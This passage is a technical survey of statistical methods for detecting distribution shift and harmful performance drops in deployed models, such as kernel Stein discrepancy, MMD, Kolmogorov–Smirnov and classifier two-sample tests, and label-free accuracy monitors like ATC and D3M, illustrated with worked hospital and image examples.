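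For {1, 2, 3}, the eight possible sign patterns give only four different averages (1.03, 0.99, −0.63 and −1.39), because reversing every sign doesn't change the average. The original average is the largest of the four, so the p-value is 0.25, the lowest that three cases can give. In practice, analysts draw hundreds or thousands of random patterns. Liu, Lee and Jordan use random weights instead of signs. In *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R*, Gao and Arias-Castro (2026) applied that version to 400 draws from a two-dimensional standard normal and got a p-value of 0.80, correctly finding no evidence against the model.

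Liu, Lee and Jordan proved that the error of the estimate shrinks as n^(−1/2) when the data and the model differ, and as n^(−1) when they agree. MMD has the same rates, so the test's power against any fixed difference also approaches 100% as n grows. In the standard normal example, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is roughly 3/n. With 1,000 cases it is about 0.003, the KSD² produced by a mean shift of 0.07 standard deviations.

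Independent random signs work when the cases are independent. Hourly measurements from the same patient resemble each other, so independent signs underestimate how much the average of u fluctuates, and the test raises too many false alarms. Chwialkowski and colleagues therefore also offer signs that tend to stay the same from one observation to the next. They recommend thinning the sequence first, because strongly correlated data contain less information and give the test less power.

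### Detecting a shift with a fitted model

A shift detector based on KSD compares the new data with the fitted model, so any error in the model counts as a difference. Suppose the source patients' values follow a standard normal distribution and the analyst estimates its mean from 100 patients. The estimate will typically be off by about 0.1, which corresponds to a KSD² of 0.006. With 1,000 new patients the threshold is 0.003, so the test will report a shift more than half the time, even if the distribution has not changed.

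Chwialkowski and colleagues examined how much data a flexible density model needs by fitting one to draws from a standard normal and testing it on 500 separate draws. When the model was fitted on 5,000 draws, the test's p-values were evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they would be for a perfect model. Even when it was fitted on 500, the test rarely rejected it. However, a standard normal is easy to model, and images or full medical records would need a far better density estimator.

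As a safeguard, the analyst can run the same test on source data held out from fitting. If the test rejects the model there too, a rejection at the new hospital is not evidence of a shift. The analyst can then compare the two KSD estimates, or use MMD on the two samples, which does not require fitting a density.

The model must also be fitted without using the new data. Gao and Arias-Castro point out that the standard bootstrap treats the model as fixed, so its parameters have to come from independent data. Fitting the model to the new data would instead test whether any member of a family of models fits them. A normal distribution refitted at the new hospital would take on the new patients' mean, and the shift would go undetected.

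That second question still matters to someone choosing a density model, and it needs a different bootstrap. *Composite goodness-of-fit test with the Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Brück, Reimoser and Baier, 2025) shows that estimating the parameters adds a random term to the statistic, and that an earlier wild bootstrap for this problem is invalid. The paper's replacement refits the model to every resample. *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (Huang and Niu, 2025) corrects for the effect of estimating the parameters with a single fit, which takes much less computation.

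### Kernels that ignore distant points

A sample can have a KSD close to zero without being close to the model. *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels* (Gorham and Mackey, 2017) proved that with a Gaussian or Matérn kernel and three or more features, the KSD of a sequence of samples can shrink to zero while the samples move ever further from a normal model. This is consistent with the result that KSD is zero only for equal distributions, because each sample in the sequence still has a KSD above zero.

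Their counterexample places n points in a ball, so far apart that the kernel similarity between any two is negligible. Only the terms that pair a point with itself remain. For a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and d features, each of these terms equals |x|² + d, so dividing their sum by n² gives the average of |x|² + d, divided by n. The ball's radius must grow slightly faster than n^(1/d) to hold n widely spaced points, so |x|² grows roughly as n^(2/d). |x|²/n therefore approaches zero only if d is at least 3.

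The inverse multiquadric (IMQ) kernel avoids the problem because its similarity falls off slowly:

k(x, y) = (c² + |x − y|²)^β, with β between −1 and 0

With c = 1 and β = −½, the IMQ kernel gives two points ten units apart a similarity of 0.10, while a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives them about 2 × 10⁻²². Gorham and Mackey proved that KSD with an IMQ kernel approaches zero only if the sample approaches the model. Their proof covers a large class of models, including mixtures of Gaussians with the same covariance.

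The choice of kernel also matters for ordinary tests. Gorham and Mackey repeated an experiment by Chwialkowski and colleagues, who had found that their test lost power as the number of features grew. The data were 500 standard normal cases with a random number between 0 and 1 added to the first feature. The table gives the share of 400 simulations in which each test detected the change.

| Test | 2 features | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
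|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSD, Gaussian kernel | 100% | 88% | 29% | 12% | 2% |
| KSD, IMQ kernel | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Older test for normality | 100% | 100% | 91% | 57% | 26% |

With 25 features, the Gaussian kernel did worse than a test that raised an alarm at random 5% of the time. The IMQ kernel is therefore the better default, although this experiment covers only one kind of change and at most 25 features. The IMQ kernel's guarantee does not extend to models with very heavy tails. If the score is bounded, as it is for Student's t distribution, KSD can approach zero for a sample that does not match the model, with any kernel that vanishes at large distances. Gorham and Mackey suggest changing the Stein operator for these models.

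### Changes in the size of separate groups

KSD is very insensitive to changes in the proportions of well-separated groups, a kind of shift that matters in medicine. Suppose the model consists of two equally large groups with means of −3 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, but 90% of cases in the new data come from the lower group. A simple average would reveal the shift, since it falls from 0 to −2.4. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, MMD² is 0.18, but KSD² is less than 0.0001, about the same as for a single normal distribution that moves by 0.01 standard deviations.

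The score depends on the slope of the log density, which does not change within a group when the whole group's density is multiplied by a constant. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) explains that only the region between the groups carries information about their relative size, and few or no cases fall there. If sick and healthy patients form well-separated groups, a change in prevalence rescales each group's density in this way, so KSD is poor at detecting label shift in such data.

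How much this matters depends on how far apart the groups are. Gorham and Mackey drew a sample from only one of two groups whose means were three standard deviations apart, and KSD with an IMQ kernel clearly detected that the other was missing. When the groups are further apart, KSD can fail to detect even a completely missing group. *Adaptive MCMC via Combining Local Samplers* (2018) cites an experiment in which KSD could not distinguish a sample from one group from a sample from both at practical sample sizes.

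A monitoring system can work around the problem by assigning each new case to its nearest group and comparing the group sizes with those in the source data. Another approach is to add noise until the groups overlap. The generative models studied in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) learn the score at many noise levels. But according to *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026), training that averages over noise levels can still get the proportions wrong, because the groups remain separate at some of those levels.

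### Contamination and tolerance

A few bad records can be enough to reject the model. Suppose 1% of new cases have a placeholder value of 10 where a laboratory result is missing, and the other 99% follow the standard normal model exactly. The good records contribute nothing to KSD² on average, so KSD² equals 0.01² × u(10, 10) = 0.0001 × 101, or about 0.01. This is three times the threshold for 1,000 cases. If the placeholder were 100, one record in a thousand would have the same effect on KSD².

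A hospital may want to know about placeholder values in its data without having them trigger the same alarm as a change in its patients. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) studies how such contamination affects KSD tests. Standard tests may be sensitive to even vanishingly small amounts of it. "Tilted" kernels, which give less weight to extreme points, can fix that. Even with these kernels, a large enough sample will eventually reveal any fixed error in the model, however small.

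The paper therefore proposes a test that allows the data's distribution to differ from the model by up to a chosen KSD. The test subtracts this tolerance from the statistic and rejects only if the remainder is too large. This suits shift detection, because a fitted density is never exactly right. But the analyst has to choose the tolerance, and the test can miss real shifts that fall within it. With the ordinary Gaussian kernel, a tolerance just large enough to allow the placeholders would also allow a mean shift of 0.13 standard deviations.

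### Reducing the cost

Like the full MMD estimate, the KSD estimate uses every pair of cases, and the bootstrap has to sum over the pairs again for each set of random signs or weights. Liu, Lee and Jordan also tried an estimate that uses each case only once, like the fastest version of MMD. Its computing time is proportional to n, but the test based on it was much less powerful in their experiments.

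The test in *A Linear-Time Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2017) keeps running time proportional to n in a different way. It takes the function that best separates the data from the model and evaluates it at a few locations. The result depends on choosing those locations well, which can use up part of the data. Random features, which speed up MMD, are less suitable here. *Nyström Kernel Stein Discrepancy Tests* (Kalinke, Szabó and Sriperumbudur, 2026) reports that they produce a statistic that cannot distinguish between many distributions.

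Kalinke and colleagues instead use the Nyström method, with its small set of reference points, to speed up both the estimate and the bootstrap. They prove that the false alarm rate still approaches its intended level as the sample grows, and that the smallest detectable difference shrinks at the same rate as in the full test. In experiments where the data points were directions on a sphere or whole curves, the Nyström test had about the same power as the full test and took substantially less time.

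## Which tests detect a shift in practice, and with how much data?

A hospital that wants to detect a shift has to choose what to compare as well as which test to use. It could compare raw patient records, a few features computed from them, or the predictions of a model it already runs. Analysts usually reduce each case to a short list of numbers, called its representation, then use a two-sample test to compare a window of recent cases with a reference set from the source data. If they test each number separately, they have to correct for multiple testing.

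*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a version of this procedure for hospital records. The researchers represented the data with the outputs of a neural network trained on the source data, then compared these outputs using MMD, moving a 14-day window through the new data. They chose 14 days partly because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

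The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. For every value z, the analyst finds the share of cases at or below z in each sample. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares:

D = maximum over z of |F_source(z) − F_target(z)|

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of a single feature in two samples. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 30% of the source patients are aged 50 or under, but 45% of the new patients are, D is at least 0.15. For a p-value below 0.05, D has to exceed about 0.19 with 100 cases in each sample, or about 0.06 with 1,000. The test can detect a change in the spread or shape of a feature as well as in its average, and it doesn't require choosing a kernel width.

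A record with 34 features requires 34 tests. If each had a 5% false alarm rate and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 83%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the analyst reports a shift only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/34, or about 0.0015. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less, however the features are related. The correction also lowers power, because with 100 cases per sample D now has to exceed about 0.27.

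### Testing a classifier's outputs

A deployed classifier already reduces each case to a few numbers, so analysts can look for shift by comparing these outputs on old and new data. This is called black-box shift detection because the analyst doesn't need to know how the classifier works. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August that flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays. In January the same classifier flags 5%, so the X-rays must have changed.

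Under label shift, this comparison can replace a comparison of the unknown labels. The classifier in the earlier worked example flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, so

share flagged = 0.10 + 0.70 × prevalence

The share of patients flagged changes if and only if the prevalence does, unless the classifier flags sick and healthy patients equally often, in which case the 0.70 becomes zero. For this to hold with more than two labels, the confusion matrix, the table of how often each label receives each prediction, must be invertible. Every label in the target must also occur in the source.

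Testing a classifier's outputs avoids the loss of statistical power that high-dimensional data cause. On handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues found that this approach detected label shift better than a kernel test on the images, and almost as well as a test that used the true labels. The test had more power when the classifier was more accurate.

The method can also detect other kinds of shift, but only if they affect the classifier's outputs. A blurry scanner, for example, may make the classifier less confident.

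### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

The classifier two-sample test trains a new classifier to distinguish source cases from target cases (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016, *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*). The analyst labels every source case 0 and every target case 1, mixes them, and trains the classifier on part of the mixture to predict these labels. If the distributions are the same, its accuracy on the remaining cases should be close to 50%. With 100 held-out cases, that accuracy would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so accuracy above about 58% indicates a shift at the 5% level.

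If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power of the test with n held-out cases is approximately

Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and 0.82 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate. The formula gives these sample sizes:

| True accuracy | Held-out cases needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 70% | about 37 |

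The analyst also needs separate cases to train the classifier. A flexible classifier can find more complicated differences but usually needs more training data, which leaves fewer cases for the test. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a small neural network to distinguish conference papers on different topics, such as Bayesian methods and deep learning. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, it detected the difference every time for all five pairs of topics. The full MMD test detected it 88% to 100% of the time.

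The classifier's accuracy also gives a minimum size for the shift. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, use the test to check whether self-driving cars met similar traffic in different road tests. They show that twice the classifier's advantage over 50% is a lower bound on the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the true accuracy is 60%, some kinds of traffic scene must together be at least 20 percentage points more common in one dataset than in the other.

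### *Failing Loudly* and its reproduction

The best-known comparison of these methods is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). It altered the test images of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in ten ways, which included adding noise, rotating and zooming, making tiny changes calculated to mislead a classifier, and removing images of one class. Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. The tests used a 5% significance level and samples of 10 to 10,000 target images, except for MMD, which was limited to 1,000 because of the computation it requires.

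| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Classifier's predicted labels, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

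The figures are the share of shifts detected, averaged over all the alterations. The best overall method was black-box shift detection with a KS test on the probability of each class and a Bonferroni correction. It did much better than a test on the predicted labels, which discard the classifier's confidence. MMD on the same probabilities detected only 50% of shifts with 1,000 images, so detection depended on the test as well as the representation.

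The classifier two-sample test did poorly with small samples. Rabanser and colleagues trained a large neural network on half of the data, so the network had only 50 target images to learn from when the sample had 100.

Detection also depended heavily on the kind of shift. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 97% of large rotations, translations and zooms, 40% of cases where images of one class were missing, and 10% of cases with slight noise. Increasing the sample to 10,000 images did not improve detection of slight noise.

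The tests also detected a shift between MNIST's original training and test images, which researchers had assumed came from the same distribution. The images that looked most typical of the test set were often sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. This difference did not harm the classifier.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues reproduced part of this experiment in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (October 2026), rerunning KS on raw pixels, KS on random combinations of pixels, and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the originals by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the method. For MMD with 1,000 images, the difference was 0.7 points. The two largest differences, each about 14 points, were for KS on random combinations of pixels, and the one at 1,000 images remains unexplained.

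Pullu and colleagues confirmed the results for the simpler methods but not for the best-performing one, because they did not rerun the tests on classifier outputs. Their detection rates also varied widely around the averages. When an alteration changed both the images and the class frequencies, all three methods detected it in every MNIST trial but in only about 60% of CIFAR-10 trials. Neither KS method detected any of the tiny misleading changes to CIFAR-10 images, and MMD detected 7%.

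### Aerial photographs and hospital patients

Shifts between independently collected datasets are more realistic than artificial noise. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks to classify aerial photographs and tested them on two other collections. On the collection where accuracy fell most, the smallest network's accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 84.4% and the best network's from 98.8% to 91.5%. They tried to detect the shift from the networks' internal features, using three open-source libraries and windows of 16, 32 or 64 images.

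Detection generally improved with window size. For the smallest network on this collection, the Cramér–von Mises test had a high detection rate even with 16 images. This test adds up squared differences between the cumulative curves instead of taking the largest difference. A test based on the Hellinger distance between histograms had a low detection rate in small windows. The researchers applied these tests only to shifted windows and did not report false alarm rates, so a test could have a perfect detection rate simply by raising an alarm in every window.

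Detectors that score each image separately had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. With their thresholds set to catch 95% of the shifted images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones. Comparing whole windows of images is therefore a better way to detect this sort of shift, although a drone may have to wait for the window to fill.

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, measured both kinds of error on real hospital data from a public sepsis dataset. They used patients from one hospital as the reference and ran KS tests with a Bonferroni correction on 34 features. For each of several batch sizes, they drew 100 batches of other patients from the same hospital and 100 from a second hospital. Their drift score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 at 25 patients per batch and 1.00 at 100 or more.

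With a threshold fixed in advance using only the first hospital, the detector raised no false alarms in 100 batches, which is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3%. It needed 500 patients per batch to catch every batch from the second hospital, although 100 were enough to rank the batches perfectly, so the threshold was higher than this pair of hospitals required. The score appears to be the share of features that changed significantly (a reported 0.412, for example, is 14/34), so the threshold of 0.30 would require at least 11 changed features.

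### How the representation affects detection

Tests on different representations of the same images can give opposite results. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their brightness. They then compared windows of 200 images using a fast approximation of MMD. Tests on the internal features of two public classifiers raised an alarm in 97% of cases, while tests on the classifiers' outputs did so in 52%.

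Another experiment made six changes to the internal features in directions that the classifiers' final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. The test on internal features flagged all six, and the test on outputs flagged none. Internal features are therefore the better choice for detecting any change in the images, while outputs are better for detecting changes in what the classifier does.

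A badly chosen column can make a test on raw records raise false alarms. Pullu and colleagues also tested 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They added an artificial label and changed its relation to the other columns, either gradually or suddenly. The KS test raised an alarm in every batch, with or without the change. ID columns differed by about 0.20 between the reference rows and the batches, while the change to the label produced a difference of only about 0.06. The researchers could not tell whether the large number of distinct IDs or their sampling of the rows caused the larger difference.

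Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring using census records with 14 features. In one experiment the data did not change, and in another the age column shifted gradually over ten days. For each test, the table gives the number of days with a false alarm and the share of days during the shift on which it raised an alarm with 200 records a day.

| Test | False alarm days, 50 records | False alarm days, 200 records | Detection, 5-year shift | Detection, 20-year shift |
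|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

MMD did not detect even a 20-year shift in age. As with the single altered laboratory value discussed earlier, a change in one feature can go undetected among many others. The census data also include a weighting column with values in the hundreds of thousands. Singh does not list rescaling among the preprocessing steps, so this column may have dominated the distances between records and made the age shift harder to detect.

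The study is small, and its false alarm rates look too low. A test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. The Bonferroni correction also made no difference to the results in the study's tables, although the text describes a substantial reduction. The comparison of detection rates is therefore more useful than the exact number of false alarms.

### Window size and the share of data affected

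A fixed threshold can fail in small windows, as it does with the population stability index, a standard measure in credit scoring. The index divides a feature into bins, usually ten, and adds up (q − p) × log(q/p), where p and q are the shares of old and new cases in each bin. Many companies treat a value above 0.2 as a shift. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an average value of about 9/n for n new cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. With 14 features checked every day, an alarm on all 30 days is not surprising. A permutation test avoids this problem because its threshold adapts to the size of the window.

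A larger window also helps when only some of the cases have changed. The best method in *Failing Loudly* had these detection rates:

| Images altered | Sample of 100 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% |

If a shift affects only a share s of cases, every difference between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to s. Sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so detecting a small shift in 10% of cases takes roughly 100 times as many cases as detecting the same shift in all of them. If the analyst knows which cases might have changed, such as those from one new scanner, testing them separately can take far less data.

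More data does not help if ordinary batches differ from each other by more than the shift. The Trendyol batches each had about 2.75 million rows. The strong form of the artificial change altered about 26% of the labels in a fully affected batch, and the fast version of MMD detected 80% of affected batches with a false alarm rate of 3%. The weak form altered about 1.4% of the labels, and the test detected none of the batches it affected.

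Pullu and colleagues set the threshold using normal variation between batches, including one batch with unusually large product collections. That batch triggered the only false alarm in each experiment. In a sense the detection was correct, because the batch was different, though the researchers had not altered it.

### Features that change together

Tests on separate features compare only the distribution of each feature, so they miss a change in how features vary together. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are light and receive a low dose of a drug, while the other half are heavy and receive a high dose. A software fault then assigns the recorded doses to patients at random:

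| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Light patient, low dose | 50% | 25% |
| Light patient, high dose | 0% | 25% |
| Heavy patient, low dose | 0% | 25% |
| Heavy patient, high dose | 50% | 25% |

Half of the patients are still light and half of the doses are still low. Separate tests of weight and dose therefore cannot detect the shift, however many records they use, even though half of the records now have the wrong dose.

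A test on both features together can detect the fault. If both features have values of 0 or 1, MMD² with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 is 0.039 instead of zero. A classifier two-sample test could reach 75% accuracy by labelling the two impossible combinations "new" and the others "old", but the classifier must be able to recognise combinations. Ordinary logistic regression would do no better than guessing because it only adds up separate effects for weight and dose.

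Pullu and colleagues found a similar contrast in artificial data streams where the relation between features and label changed. On two of the five families of streams, separate KS tests detected none of the changes, while MMD and tests on random combinations of features detected all of them. The researchers included the label as a column in the test, so some of the success may have come from a change in label frequencies.

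### Dependent observations

Standard KS, permutation and classifier tests treat every case as independent. Suppose a window contains 1,000 heart-rate readings, 50 from each of 20 patients, and any two readings from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. Their average is only as precise as the average of 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 39, independent readings. A KS test that assumes 1,000 independent cases will often mistake the peculiarities of 20 patients for a shift. Rabanser and colleagues left correlation between successive observations as an open problem.

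Afdideh and colleagues avoided the problem by using one row per patient. An analyst who wants to keep all the readings can run a permutation test that shuffles each patient's readings as a group. The relevant sample size is then closer to the number of patients than to the number of readings.

Comparing every window with the same reference set is another reason the test results are not independent. If the reference patients happen to be unusually old, each new window will look too young, and false alarms will come in runs. Several alarms in a row are therefore weaker evidence of a shift than the same number of alarms from independent tests. Repeating the comparison with a second reference sample can show whether the first was unusual.

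## How can harm from a shift be recognised without labels?

A two-sample test can show that a hospital's patients have changed, but not whether its model now makes more mistakes. With enough data, such a test flags trivial changes. If the share of women rises from 50.0% to 50.5%, a standard test on 200,000 records from each period gives a p-value of about 0.002, although the change probably affects few predictions. A change that ruins a model can also be too small to detect. For example, Pullu and colleagues' KS tests missed tiny, misleading alterations to CIFAR-10 images.

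Even a large shift may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example with two round clouds of points, one for each label, whose centres are four standard deviations apart. The share of one label falls from 70% to 30%. A classifier with its boundary halfway between the clouds misclassifies 2.3% of the cases with each label, so its overall error rate stays at 2.3%. They argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only when the model's error, or another measure the user cares about, has risen by more than a chosen tolerance.

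### Why every method needs an assumption

Labels would show whether a model's error has risen, but they often arrive late. A bank, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Unlabelled inputs alone cannot reveal harm, as in the example of the swapped cat and dog labels, so a forecast of the error based on them can be far wrong.

Imagine two worlds with the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target inputs. In world A, a classifier is wrong on a share e of the target cases. In world B, every target label is the opposite of what it is in world A, so the classifier is wrong on a share 1 − e. A method without target labels receives identical data in both worlds, so it must give the same forecast, a, in both. The true error rates are |1 − 2e| apart, and the forecast must miss one of them by at least half that distance:

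max(|a − e|, |a − (1 − e)|) ≥ |1 − 2e| / 2

If e is 10%, the forecast is wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of the worlds. An alarm has the same problem, because it goes off equally often in both. If its false alarm rate in world A is 5%, it detects the harm in world B only 5% of the time, however many inputs it receives.

A complete reversal of the labels is unlikely, but the same argument applies if only one group of patients has different labels. The covariate shift assumption rules out world B wherever the source data cover the target inputs, but both worlds remain possible for kinds of input that the source data lack.

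### Testing whether two datasets are close enough

A closeness test checks whether two distributions differ by more than an acceptable amount, ε, rather than whether they differ at all. Zhou, Peng and colleagues developed a version based on MMD in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2026). The analyst can set ε to the distance between two datasets on which the model is known to work well, such as two earlier years of hospital records, and then test whether the new data are further than ε from the source data.

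The null hypothesis here allows the two distributions to differ by up to ε, so the threshold cannot come from a permutation test, which is valid only if the null hypothesis makes them equal. Zhou and colleagues instead use a normal approximation. When the distributions differ, the estimated distance is approximately normal around its true value, with a standard deviation of σ/√m for m cases per sample. For a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is ε + 1.645σ/√m.

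Plain MMD is an imperfect measure for this purpose, because two pairs of distributions can have the same MMD even though one pair is much easier to tell apart. MMD² depends only on the gap between the average similarity within the distributions and the average similarity between them. The same gap can occur when the points are tightly clustered and when they are scattered:

| | Similarity within each distribution | Similarity between them | MMD² | Adjusted distance |
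|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly clustered | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Scattered | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.028 |

In an experiment with 50 cases per sample, Zhou and colleagues held MMD² at 0.005 and varied the clustering. The p-values of a two-sample test fell as the points became more clustered, and the researchers link this to changes in how much the MMD estimate fluctuates. Their adjusted distance takes clustering into account. For a Gaussian kernel, it is

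MMD² / [4 − E k(x, x′) − E k(y, y′)]

The denominator always lies between 2 and 4, so the adjustment can change the comparison of two pairs by at most a factor of two. It also helped only modestly in the experiments. Depending on ε, average power across five benchmark datasets was 92% to 97% with plain MMD and 95% to 98% with the adjusted distance.

Using a closeness test to detect harm assumes that performance falls as the distance between inputs grows. In world B, the inputs are at zero distance from those in world A, yet the classifier still fails. When the sample is small, the absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the inputs are close. A hospital that wants positive evidence of closeness can make "too far apart" the null hypothesis and test whether the data reject it.

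### Forecasting accuracy

Other methods predict a model's accuracy on the target directly. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses the model's own confidence, such as the probability it gives to its chosen label. If a model is right on 90% of labelled source cases, the analyst finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below, say 0.70. If 25% of the unlabelled target cases fall below 0.70, the predicted accuracy is 75%.

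The number of cases below the threshold must equal the number of errors, but the model does not have to be wrong on those particular cases. ATC relies on the two numbers still being equal in the target data. If the model makes new mistakes with high confidence, the accuracy forecast will be too high.

Another method uses the agreement between models, which an analyst can calculate without labels. On many shifts where models' target accuracy is a linear function of their source accuracy, agreement between pairs of models follows nearly the same line. Suppose pairs that agree on 90% of source cases agree on 80% of target cases, and pairs that agree on 80% of source cases agree on 65% of target cases. The line through these points is 1.5 × source − 55, so a model with 86% source accuracy should have about 74% target accuracy. In practice, analysts fit the line on the probit scale. The method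 assumes that accuracy and agreement follow the same line, and it can fail when models share a shortcut, because they may then agree on the same wrong answers.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A value of 1 means the method put the models in the right order, and −1 means it reversed the order.

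| Target data | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Portraits of blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
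| Chest X-rays of sick women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

ATC and agreement were among the four best methods overall, but they failed on both medical datasets. The poor result for agreement on Camelyon17 is unsurprising, since models' accuracies before and after the shift are not strongly linearly correlated there. On the portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most blond people in the training data are women. Yu and colleagues explain that models learn this spurious correlation and confidently classify blond men as not blond. Methods that rely on confidence therefore miss these errors.

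Earlier researchers most often tested their methods on artificial corruptions. Many of the methods do well on these, although only four of the ten scored above 0.7 on corrupted ImageNet images. A method can also have a high rank correlation when its predicted accuracies are far from the true ones. If it predicts 95%, 90% and 85% for models whose true accuracies are 60%, 50% and 40%, its rank correlation is 1 because it puts the models in the right order. *ODP-Bench* therefore shows when a hospital could use these methods to choose between models, but not whether the chosen model would be safe.

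### Monitoring disagreement

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) introduced a monitor called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. It looks for inputs whose right answer is uncertain given the source data. Models that fit the source data equally well tend to agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

D3M needs little compute to create these alternative models. The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single output. The deployed model uses the average prediction, and random draws from the distribution serve as the predictions of the alternative models.

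To calibrate the monitor, the developers draw a small random sample of held-out source cases, for example 50. They generate 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for the sample and record the highest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the deployed model. Repeating this for 1,000 samples shows how high this maximum normally gets. In use, the monitor repeats the calculation on 50 new unlabelled cases and raises an alarm if the result is among the highest 10% of the calibration values. It does not need the training data at this stage, which helps when privacy rules restrict access to patient records.

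The table gives the share of harmful shifts that D3M detected.

| Cases per check | Heart disease at other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue images from a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 cases, MMD with a learned kernel detected 27%, 5% and 69% of these shifts. Detectron, an older disagreement monitor that needs the training data and retrains a network for each check, detected 82%, 83% and 96%.

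D3M would probably do worse in a real hospital than in these tests. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well they detected the shifts being tested, which a hospital cannot do for a shift that has not happened yet. They also averaged only the training runs in which the false alarm rate on fresh source data was below 10%. A hospital could apply that check too, but results still varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease at 50 cases.

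D3M was also tested for false alarms when changes are harmless, using more than 200,000 patient records from seven hospitals. A model trained on older records to predict death within 14 days lost little or no performance in later years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 performed worse when patients over 85 were mixed in, and all the methods detected that shift.

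D3M assumes that the relation of label to input stays the same. Even then, disagreement does not prove that the deployed model is wrong, because the alternative models may be wrong instead. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that a large enough rise in disagreement implies a rise in error, but no real shift can meet its condition. Disagreement would have to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the source and target inputs, and the probability of any event, including disagreement, can change by at most that distance. The case for D3M therefore rests on the experiments. Their theory also implies that the monitor has little power at any sample size if the alternatives can disagree with the deployed model at least as much on source data as on target data. This is more likely when the deployed model is poorly trained.

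### New population or faulty data?

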